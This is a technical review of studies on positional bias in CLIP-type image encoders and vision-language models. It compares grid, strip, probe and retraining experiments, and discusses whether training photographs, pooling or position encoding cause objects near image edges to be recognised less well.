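In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (April 2026), Chew and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles onto textured canvases divided into a seven-by-seven grid. Each of 3,000 pictures appeared once in the central cell and once in a random cell of the outer ring. They also used 418 photographs from the What'sUp dataset, which show an object on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. They counted "on" as central and the other three arrangements as off-centre. For each photograph, the encoder chose between captions naming the object, the furniture, both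 (the right answer) or something else.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the smallest of three object sizes on the grid. B and L are model sizes, the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Encoder | Grid: centre | Grid: outer ring | Photographs: centre | Photographs: off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP B/32 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 62.9 | 31.9 |
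| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 94.2 | 76.7 |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 65.7 | 10.5 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 87.6 | 46.0 |

The team tested 17 encoders released between 2021 and 2025 on the photographs, and all did worse off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. On the grid, the gaps are only 2 to 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the answers are independent. The grid gaps are 0.16 to 0.24 in log-odds, compared with 0.61 between the top and bottom rows in LLaVA-NeXT. The gap persisted with larger objects.

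The two tests probably measure different things. OpenAI's L/14 has the smallest gap of the four on the photographs and the largest on the grid, while OpenCLIP's B/32 has the largest on the photographs and the smallest on the grid. In the photographs, a single vector has to represent both the object and a piece of furniture. OpenCLIP's B/32 scored 10.5 per cent off-centre, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have been biased towards a wrong caption, such as one naming only the chair. A pot on a table is also more familiar than a pot under one. Leaving out the "under" photographs didn't remove the gap, but the grid is still the better measure of location alone.

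### Where the off-centre object gets lost

Chew and colleagues blame the pooling. They approximated the image vector x as a sum of CLIP's vectors for single words, choosing non-negative weights w that minimise

|Cw − x|² + 2λ Σ wᵢ

where the columns of C are the word vectors and a larger λ leaves fewer words with any weight. For a photograph with a dog in the middle, "dog" had a weight of 0.034. With the dog near the edge, "dog" disappeared from the top of the list and "table" rose from 0.121 to 0.145. In the encoder's last layer, the class token attended mainly to the middle of the image, while patch tokens still attended to objects elsewhere. The team concluded that the patch vectors keep the information and the class token loses it.

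The evidence for this account is mostly example images. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that has no class token, also had a 27.5-point gap on the photographs, so the class token can't be the whole explanation.

The proposed remedy doesn't test the account well either. It stops the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and rescales its attention to the patches:

new weight of patch j = aⱼ / (a₁ + … + a_N)

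This divides every patch's weight by the same number, so a central patch keeps the same advantage over one at the edge. Accordingly, the average gap on the grid barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. On the photographs, off-centre accuracy rose by 8.9 points on average, but central accuracy also rose, so the gap narrowed only from 36.3 to 32.0 points. Reducing the weights of central patches relative to the others would be a more direct test.

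The team also drew red boxes around objects found by a separate detector. On average across the 17 encoders, the boxes raised off-centre accuracy on the photographs from 33.1 to 40.8 per cent but lowered central accuracy from 70.1 to 63.2. On the grid, they widened the gap to 4.8 points.

### Strips that do better at the top and bottom

*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, from November 2025, reports nearly the opposite pattern. Wu and Albreiki divided each image into seven segments, apparently horizontal strips. To measure how much a strip's content mattered, they left it in place, covered the rest of the image with CLIP's average colour and checked whether the encoder could still retrieve the right caption. To measure positional bias, they moved each strip through all seven positions, again covering everything else. Since a strip's content stays the same as it moves, any difference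 between its positions comes from the encoder, while differences between strips at the same position come from their content.

The middle strips were the most informative. But in Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, five of the seven strips did best near the beginning and end of the patch sequence, especially the beginning. The encoder has no raster order, so "beginning" and "end" can only mean the top and bottom of the image.

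The next table shows how much caption retrieval varied with position on COCO photographs, measured as the standard deviation across positions divided by the mean, averaged over the seven strips.

| Encoder | Variation with position |
|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 0.200 |
| CLIP B/16 | 0.098 |
| CLIP L/14 | 0.129 |
| CLIP L/14, 336-pixel images | 0.119 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.140 |
| SigLIP Base | 0.160 |

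Halving the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels halved the variation. SigLIP mainly favoured the top, which Wu and Albreiki attribute to its training loss, but its training images and pooling also differ from CLIP's.

OpenAI's B/32 and L/14 encoders appear in both studies, so the same weights favour the middle in one test and the edges in the other. The masking could be responsible, because a strip in the middle has an artificial border above and below it, while a strip at the top or bottom has only one. Adding a plain band above and below the whole image would give every strip two borders. The strips also span the full width of the image, so the strip test can't detect a weakness at the left and right edges, which the outer ring of the grid includes.

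### What the tests of data and position encoding changed

Wu and Albreiki argue that the training data can't fully explain the bias, because the middle of a photograph is the most informative part and the encoder favours the ends. This argument depends on the strip test, and the grid test found a preference for the centre. One of their own results also suggests that the training photographs may have an effect. In L/14, a strip did better in its original place than anywhere else except the ends, as one would expect if the encoder had learned what usually appears where.

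In a retraining experiment, a copy of Long-CLIP was fine-tuned on captions with their sentences shuffled, while the photographs stayed the same. Moving the first part of a caption to the end then lowered retrieval by 20 points instead of 30, so sentence order in the training captions affects the text encoder. The image encoder's average variation hardly changed, going from 0.102 to 0.108 on the same dataset.

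The comparison of position encodings is also mainly about text. TULIP, the model with rotary encoding, uses it only in its text encoder, so the comparison provides little evidence about position encoding in images. Moving the first part of a caption two places lowered accuracy from 66 to 6.5 per cent in TULIP and from 58 to 49 per cent in Long-CLIP.

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) changed the position encoding of an image encoder. They first trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its output vector. The images were micrographs of materials, which look much the same everywhere, so their content revealed little about a patch's position. A score (R²) of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, scored 0.97, its predecessor DINOv2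 scored 0.86, and CLIP scored only 0.12.

They then replaced DINOv2's learned embeddings with ALiBi, which lowers attention between patches as they get farther apart, and measured distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined. Although they fine-tuned this model to reproduce the original's vectors, its score fell to −0.06. A control model with a fixed code for each absolute position relearned the location patterns during the same fine-tuning. The position encoding therefore determines whether an encoder can show this kind of bias, even when the training images stay the same.

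Training also affects how encoders represent position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that the grid of positions collapses towards a single curve by the middle layers of a transformer trained on labelled images, while DINOv2 keeps it as a nearly flat sheet. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language* (2025), An, Kang and colleagues shuffled the tiles of an image and compared the patch vectors from CLIP-type encoders before and after. The middle layers were sensitive to the arrangement, but the final embedding hardly was.

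These results make position embeddings a less likely cause of positional bias in CLIP than in DINOv2. But probes for location don't measure recognition. An encoder's output could contain little information about where a dog is and still represent the dog poorly when it is near the edge of the image.

### Captions or pooling in the ResNet comparison

The best evidence that image–text training causes the bias comes from comparing two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Wu and Albreiki found that the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels stayed fairly stable as they changed the position of image strips. CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on image–text pairs, was more accurate when the strips were at the beginning or end than in the middle.

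However, the two networks also differ in architecture. CLIP's ResNet replaces the usual average pooling with attention pooling and adds a learned position embedding just before it (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*). Either change could produce the bias even without training on captions. Repeating the strip test with the embedding removed would be a simple check. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) found that removing it harmed image-quality judgments less in CLIP's ResNet than in its transformer, so the network should still work well enough.

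An older experiment found the opposite difference between the same kinds of network. In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted 614 cut-out objects on plain natural backgrounds at 441 locations and divided the accuracy at each location by the model's best. CLIP's ResNet-50 had slightly more even accuracy across the image than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Objects near the border were partly outside the frame, so cropping caused some of the loss there, but both networks received the same images.

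Average pooling doesn't necessarily remove location information either. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) recovered an object's absolute location from the spatially averaged output of a frozen ImageNet network, because different output channels respond to different locations. It is therefore still unclear whether training on captions makes an image encoder more biased.

### Why Zhu and colleagues cleared the encoder

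Zhu and colleagues concluded that neither the encoder nor "perception" causes the bias in vision-language models. They pasted each of 1,000 captioned pictures on a white background at nine places and computed

similarity = cos(g(f(image)), E(caption))

where f is the encoder, g the projector and E the decoder's word embeddings. The similarity stayed almost the same at all nine places in five models. These included Qwen3-VL 8B, from 2025, whose accuracy on the nine-picture test ranged from 68.0 to 76.2 per cent.

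An image gives hundreds of visual tokens and a caption gives several word vectors, and the formula leaves open how each set becomes a single vector. Averaging is the obvious choice, but it would hide a good deal. The pasted picture covers a ninth of the canvas, so

average = 1/9 × picture tokens + 8/9 × white tokens

Suppose the picture's tokens have a component of 0.30 in the caption's direction at the centre and 0.24 in a corner, while the white tokens have 0.10 everywhere. The averages are 0.122 and 0.116. A 20 per cent loss in the tokens that matter becomes a 5 per cent loss in the average, and both figures round to 0.12. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore changes in the length of the average vector.)

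Unequal vector lengths could worsen this problem. The vectors for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens vary so much in length that a few long ones could dominate a plain average. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that vision transformers often produce unusually long vectors for background patches, so the similarity might depend largely on parts of the canvas that don't show the picture.

The decoder, by contrast, seems to rely on local tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that removing an object's tokens and their neighbours from LLaVA's input (about 33 tokens on average) harmed identification more than removing 40 random tokens did. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) warns that visual tokens mix so much information in the encoder's deeper layers that cosine similarity can't capture their meaning.

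The similarity test doesn't include a wrong caption for comparison, so a high and steady score might reflect something common to all images and captions. It also doesn't test competition between pictures, because its white canvas shows only one, while the accuracy test shows nine. Chew and colleagues' results suggest that an encoder may lose an off-centre object mainly when something else occupies the middle.

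### Masking through the whole model

In their second check, Zhu and colleagues used 180 composites, 20 with the matching picture at each of the nine places. They divided each composite into 400 regions, turned one region white at a time and measured how much the score of the model's answer changed. The regions that changed the score most were on the matching picture, wherever it was.

The masking maps show that the models use the right part of the image, but they can't isolate the encoder, because each masked image passes through the encoder, the projector and the decoder before the score changes. If the maps ruled out the encoder as the cause of the uneven accuracy, they would also rule out the decoder, and nothing would be left to explain it. The maps are probably not sensitive enough. A model can rely on the matching picture in every cell and still answer wrongly more often in some cells.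 With 20 pictures per position, even a direct measurement of accuracy would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues may still be right about the encoders in these models. LLaVA's decoder receives CLIP's patch vectors, which could be equally good at every position if CLIP loses off-centre objects only when it pools them into the class token. *CIVET* also found different maps for LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, which start from the same CLIP encoder. This suggests that much of the bias arises later in the model or through further training.

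### Reading one token at a time

A probe trained on single tokens would test this directly. The experimenter would paste pictures of known objects at every location, take one visual token from within each picture and train a linear classifier to name the object. A single classifier should be trained equally often on every location, because separate classifiers could each adapt to their own location, whereas the decoder applies the same weights to every token. Testing the classifier on new pictures would map accuracy by location for the encoder alone, which could be compared with the model's answers and with the class token on the same images.

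| Single-token probe | Class token | Model's answers | Likely source of the bias in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Weaker at the edges | Even | None; CLIP's bias arises in pooling and doesn't reach the decoder |
| Even | Even or weaker at the edges | Uneven | The decoder |
| Weaker in some places | Any pattern | Weaker in the same places | The encoder or projector |
| Weaker in some places | Any pattern | Weaker in other places | Both the encoder and the decoder |

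Running the probe before and after the projector would separate the projector's effect from the encoder's. Some canvases should contain one object and others nine, in case the encoder's weakness appears only when several objects compete. At 80 per cent accuracy, detecting a 5-point difference between two locations would take about 500 test pictures at each location.

Earlier studies have done parts of this experiment. Pawlowsky and colleagues applied probes to single patch vectors, but to predict location instead of identity. Wu, Kim and Akata's patch classifiers predict identity, but from ordinary scenes, where content is correlated with location because sky is usually at the top and floor at the bottom. *Grid2Matrix* avoided this correlation by using coloured squares. Its classifier identified the colours perfectly, but accuracy could still vary with position for harder objects.

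## Evidence from training photographs and captions

If a model recognises objects less well near the edge of an image, its training photographs may be the reason. This explanation requires that photographs show objects unevenly across the frame, and that training on them makes a model less accurate in the positions where objects are rare. Photographs clearly do show objects unevenly. The evidence that training on them reduces accuracy in those positions is good for small image networks but much weaker for vision-language models.

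### Where objects lie in photographs

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured ImageNet using its bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators drew around the labelled objects. For each class they averaged

centre score = 1 − max(|x|, |y|)

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the middle of the image to the middle of the object. Most classes scored high. Object centres were rare in the corners, and some of those outside the middle lay straight above, below or beside it. The boxes filled about half the image on average.

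Photographers have little choice about where to place a large object in the frame. A square object that fills half of a square photograph has sides 0.71 times as long as the photograph's, so its centre must lie in the middle 9 per cent of the area unless the frame crops the object. In LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid, such an object would be 17 patches wide and could take eight positions across and eight down. If photographers used all 64 positions equally often, the object would cover the central patches in every photograph but each corner patch in only one photograph out of 64. Spreading training objects evenly over the frame therefore requires small objects as well as varied positions.

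Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, mapped where objects appear in COCO and found that they are seldom near the edges. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, counted object centres on an 11-by-11 grid and found that objects also tend to be near the middle of the image in COCO, VOC and three smaller collections. Some collections may exaggerate this tendency because of how their images were selected. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) uses 1,000 photographs from a set of more than 60,000, whose compilers had kept only images with a distinct object.

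Web collections such as LAION have captions but no boxes marking where objects are, so counting objects by position would require an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it. Zheng's team found that detectors miss more objects near the border, so the count would make objects look more centred than they are.

The centre score also ignores direction. Aeroplanes, which tend to appear near the top of photographs, can have the same score as rugs, which tend to appear near the bottom. Measuring where each class tends to appear vertically requires the average vertical position of its boxes, with positions above and below the middle distinguished.

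### Which part of the model could learn the habit

The encoder is one possible source of the bias. CLIP is trained to produce image vectors that match their captions, and if captions mostly name a central subject, this training may do little to improve how the encoder represents objects in the corners. The centre bias reported in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* would be consistent with this explanation, and researchers attribute a similar bias in human gaze partly to photographers' tendency to centre their subjects.

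The projector is a less likely place. LLaVA's projector applies the same weights to every token separately and has no access to the token's index. It can treat a corner patch differently only if the encoder's vector reveals that the patch came from a corner, and Pawlowsky and colleagues recovered little of that information from CLIP's vectors. (Their probe was linear, so LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector might find more.)

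The decoder has access to order and position numbers. Attending to the main subject's tokens helps it learn to write captions, so it could learn to favour the central indices where those tokens usually lie. Researchers could train one of the three parts at a time, keeping the other two frozen, on photographs with the subjects moved. This would show which part learns the positional bias.

### Error rates by region of a photograph

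Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, divided LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens into first, middle and last parts, which in raster order correspond to the top, middle and bottom of the image. They report hallucinations (answers that conflict with the photograph) in 28, 21 and 15 per cent of cases respectively. They attribute the difference to rotary encoding, which they say draws attention towards later tokens.

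The same figures could arise without any positional bias. Things near the top of a photograph are often farther from the camera and therefore smaller. Suppose the model makes errors on 40 per cent of small objects and 10 per cent of large ones, wherever they are. The following (invented) shares of small objects would reproduce the published rates:

| Part of the image | Small objects | Resulting error rate |
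|---|---|---|
| Top | 60% | 28% |
| Middle | 37% | 21% |
| Bottom | 17% | 15% |

The top and bottom of an image also tend to contain different kinds of objects, and the frame cuts off some of those at the edges. The paper's main text doesn't mention matching objects by size or class. It also doesn't explain how the team assigned each hallucination to a part of the image, and the location is unclear when the model names an object that isn't there.

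With the team's remedy, the error rates fell to 11, 13 and 10 per cent. This comparison is more informative because the photographs stayed the same. The gap in log-odds between top and bottom shrank from 0.79 to 0.11, so the overall drop in errors doesn't explain why the rates became more even.

The remedy has two parts, however. One halves the spacing between the visual tokens' position numbers when text attends to them. The other runs the model a second time with the most attended visual information blurred, and computes

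final scores = 4 × normal scores − 3 × blurred scores

which penalises words that remain likely without that information. If the gap came from distance and changed steadily with it, halving the spacing should have left about 0.40 of it. The second part may have done the rest. On one version of POPE, the new spacing alone raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.3 per cent, while the blurring step alone raised it to 85.1.

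The smaller gap also may not involve position. In the invented example, a remedy that cut errors on small objects from 40 to 12 per cent would give error rates of about 11 per cent in all three parts. Publishing the error rates for the new spacing alone, separately for small and large objects, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Matching objects on size and kind

An experimenter can reduce the confusion by comparing only objects of the same class and similar size, all fully visible. Alternatively, a regression can estimate the separate contributions:

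log-odds of an error = class + b × ln(area) + c × visible share + place

The coefficients b and c describe how errors change with an object's size and how much of it is visible. The place term is the error that remains for each region of the image.

Object size affected accuracy more than position did in a test by Fatima and colleagues. Before any extra training, a ResNet-50 correctly named 36.7 per cent of objects 56 pixels wide in the corner of a 224-pixel image. Doubling the objects' width raised this to 70.2 per cent, while moving the original objects to the centre raised it only to 45.8 per cent.

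But matching objects by size isn't enough, as Zheng and colleagues showed with object detectors. All 13 detectors they compared on COCO scored 11 to 16 points higher in the central 4 per cent of the image than in the outermost ring, on a combined measure of how well they find objects and how accurately they place boxes around them. Three of them still had gaps of more than 10 points when the team compared only objects of similar size.

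The team then cut 14,976 objects out of VOC photographs, scaled them to one size and pasted them in three-by-three grids on black images. The detector they tested no longer did best in the centre. In every cell, it did better on objects that came from the middle of the original photographs. Something about the objects other than size had therefore caused much of the original gap. Perhaps photographers focus on the subject in the middle and leave the rest blurred or partly hidden.

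A regression can't correct for features that nobody measured. It also has little to compare when a class almost always appears in one part of the frame. The few aeroplanes at the bottom of photographs, for example, may be unusual in other ways, such as being parked. Cropping causes a different problem because it can cut off only objects near the edge. Even a perfect regression would estimate only the combined effect of position and could not separate the additive model's encoder, order and frequency terms.

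### Training with objects in other places

Changing the training images is a more direct test. Szabó and Horváth pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained small convolutional networks to find and name them. They trained some networks on images with digits only in the central 30 per cent of the width and height, and others on images with digits only outside the central 70 per cent. All the networks had the same architecture, and every digit was fully inside the frame. The table gives the average loss, a measure of error.

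| Digits in training | Loss with digits near the centre | Loss with digits near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 0.0004 | 6.97 |
| Near the edge | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |

Training data can therefore create a severe positional bias. Architecture matters too, since networks trained on objects near the edge worked well on objects in the centre, but not vice versa. Convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros, and Szabó and Horváth suspect that a network that never sees objects beside this padding learns to treat the border wrongly. Even when training digits were confined only to the central 60 per cent of the width and height, errors began to rise well inside the border.

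They also tried two remedies on VGG-16, an older image classifier. In the first, they trained it on photographs shifted by up to a quarter of their width and height. In the second, they kept the photographs unshifted and replaced the zero padding with circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as joined.

| Version of VGG-16 | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 100 photographs with the object at the edge |
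|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8% | 7% |
| Trained on shifted photographs | 66.4% | 62% |
| Opposite edges joined | 70.6% | 66% |

With 100 photographs, the standard error is about 5 points, so neither remedy is clearly better at the edge. Someone who had tried only one remedy might have blamed the data after shifting the photographs, or the architecture after changing the padding. The bias seems to have needed both the data and the architecture, since removing either cause was enough. Vision-language models might work the same way, with the mask and position numbers allowing the decoder to treat places differently and the photographs determining which places it favours.

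Zheng and colleagues found no advantage for the centre when they moved objects around a three-by-three grid, but a grid that coarse can miss the effect seen with VGG-16. The classifiers' accuracy fell abruptly only close to the image border, and an object inside a grid cell needn't touch the border.

Zheng's team also changed how much a detector learned from each part of the image. During training, a candidate box counts as a correct example if its overlap with a real object exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold near the border gave the detector fewer examples there, and its preference for the centre grew. Raising it in the centre reversed the preference. The photographs and architecture stayed the same, so the amount of training signal from a region affects accuracy there. Running the pasted-object test on these detectors would show whether they had learned to favour the positions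 themselves or the kinds of object usually found there.

Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images with the object in the centre and in the top right corner, at three sizes. The background was either the object's own photograph with the object painted out or a photograph from another class. The table shows accuracy for the smallest objects.

| Background | Fine-tuned | Centre | Corner |
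|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Original | Yes | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| From another class | No | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| From another class | Yes | 54.6% | 54.5% |

Fine-tuning reduced the log-odds gap from 0.37 to 0.06 on original backgrounds and nearly eliminated it on the others. The test covered only the corner used in training, so results may be less even across other positions.

More varied training images don't always help. Another ResNet-50, trained with a standard recipe that erases parts of images and mixes images together, was more accurate overall than one trained without it. But on small objects placed in the corner against an unrelated background, it scored 4.5 per cent, while the model trained without the recipe scored 7.0.

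### Dynamic attention calibration

The closest equivalent for vision-language models is dynamic attention calibration, the second method from Zhu, Tao and colleagues, who also developed uniform attention calibration. It trains a small module to adjust the decoder's attention scores for the visual tokens and leaves the rest of the model frozen. In LLaVA-1.5, the module has two layers and acts in two consecutive decoder layers.

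They took 100 COCO photographs, cut out up to three objects from each and pasted each one on white backgrounds in ten versions of varying size and position. Each version came with one question whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no", for about 5,400 questions in all. The training loss was

loss = answer error + 0.01 × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is small when the model represents the same object similarly in different places and different objects differently.

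They report no accuracy by location, so it is unknown how much the method evened out recognition across locations. They show that LLaVA-1.5's attention to a blank image became more even. They also give overall results on the three versions of POPE, which ask about absent objects chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often appear with the objects in the photograph. The yes-rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

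| Absent objects | Module | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 89.4% | 89% | 10% |
| Random | Yes | 90.8% | 88% | 7% |
| Common | No | 85.3% | 88% | 18% |
| Common | Yes | 89.5% | 86% | 7% |
| Often found together | No | 78.9% | 88% | 31% |
| Often found together | Yes | 84.1% | 86% | 18% |

The whole improvement came from fewer false "yes" answers. The model found slightly fewer of the objects that were present, so the improvement did not come from noticing objects in places it used to overlook. Recognition may still have become more uniform across the image, if gains in some places offset losses in others. But half the training questions had the answer "no", and the module may mainly have learned to give that answer more often. Without the contrastive loss, accuracy was lower than at the other settings tried but still higher than the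 unmodified model's.

A uniform accuracy map wouldn't identify the cause of the bias either. The module's layers are 576 units wide, one unit for each of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, so it can learn a separate correction for every position. It could correct a bias from rotary encoding as readily as one from centred photographs.

Showing that training data causes a positional bias would require producing the bias by changing the data. Three models could start from the same weights and train on photographs of the same objects, placed mainly in the centre for one model, mainly at the edges for another and evenly across the frame for the third. If each model's accuracy across the image followed the placement of its training objects, the photographs would clearly have influenced the bias. Any unevenness common to all three models would point to the architecture or to earlier training.

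### Learning left and right from synthetic captions

In January 2026, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa published a study of left-right symmetry breaking in which they controlled all the training data. They trained small image and text encoders from scratch on images that were rows of ten pixels. Each object occupied one pixel and had a number for its kind. An image with two objects had a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19". They tested the encoders on pairs made from five kinds of object that had never appeared together in training.

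Using more kinds of object greatly improved accuracy on the unseen pairs, while showing more arrangements of each pair made little difference.

To find out how the encoder told left from right, they split its attention scores into parts. If E holds the tokens' content vectors, P their position vectors and W the learned weights, the main part of the score is

(E + P) W (E + P)ᵀ = E W Eᵀ + E W Pᵀ + P W Eᵀ + P W Pᵀ

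The second term, which combines content with position, rose or fell steadily across the image. This attention gradient made one head attend more to the object on the right, whichever object it was, while the other three attended more to the left.

A short derivation explains why the gradient helps. Let T be the difference in attention between two objects due to their identity, and Π the difference due to their places. The left object's score exceeds the right one's by T + Π, and by −T + Π after the objects swap places. The head favours the same side both times only if

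(T + Π)(−T + Π) = Π² − T² > 0

so position must outweigh identity. Removing the position terms from the trained models confirmed that they relied on them:

| Captions in training | Kinds of object | Intact | Without the content–position term | Without all position terms in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left of" only | 20 | 82% | 55% | 50% |
| "Left of" only | 25 | 89% | 61% | 50% |
| "Left of" and "right of" | 20 | 92% | 64% | 44% |
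| "Left of" and "right of" | 25 | 82% | 56% | 40% |

(In the last two rows, the model had to rank both correct captions above all others.)

The gradient in attention arose because the captions required the model to distinguish left from right. Uneven framing can't explain it, since the objects' positions in training were random. Yamamoto and colleagues found the same gradient with four-by-four images, where the model still named single objects perfectly in positions that were new for those objects. Uneven attention therefore isn't evidence that the training photographs were unevenly framed, and it doesn't necessarily make recognition uneven. Yamamoto and colleagues also report a similar mechanism in a small model that generates text.

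The study doesn't vary how often objects appear in each part of the frame, but its models need so little compute that doing so would be easy. For example, the training images could show one kind of object mostly on the left, and the test images could then show it in all ten positions.

### Which object captions mention first

Captioning habits could affect the order in which a model describes objects even if objects were spread evenly across the photographs. Chaudhary and colleagues checked only the annotation guidelines, not the captions.

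COCO has captions and bounding boxes for the same photographs, so researchers could count how often captions name the left object first. People probably name some things before others, such as a dog before a bench, so researchers should balance photographs with the dog on the left against those with the dog on the right. With 2,500 independent captions, a left-first share of 52 per cent would be two standard errors from an even split.

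If Qwen2.5-VL simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text, about 85 per cent of comparable captions should start with the left picture. This figure comes from how often the model itself starts on the left, adjusted to a temperature of 1. A share near 55 per cent would mean that something else strengthens the habit. The most comparable captions would be those of collages and before-and-after pairs, which resemble the joined pictures used to test the model.

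In the synthetic study, every two-object caption in the "left of" condition named the left object first, yet one head in the image encoder still attended more to the right. Left-first captions evidently don't shift all of an encoder's attention to the left. But the models in that study only match images with captions. Training a small model to write captions, with the left object first in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the examples, would show whether it names the left object first as often as its training captions do, or more often.
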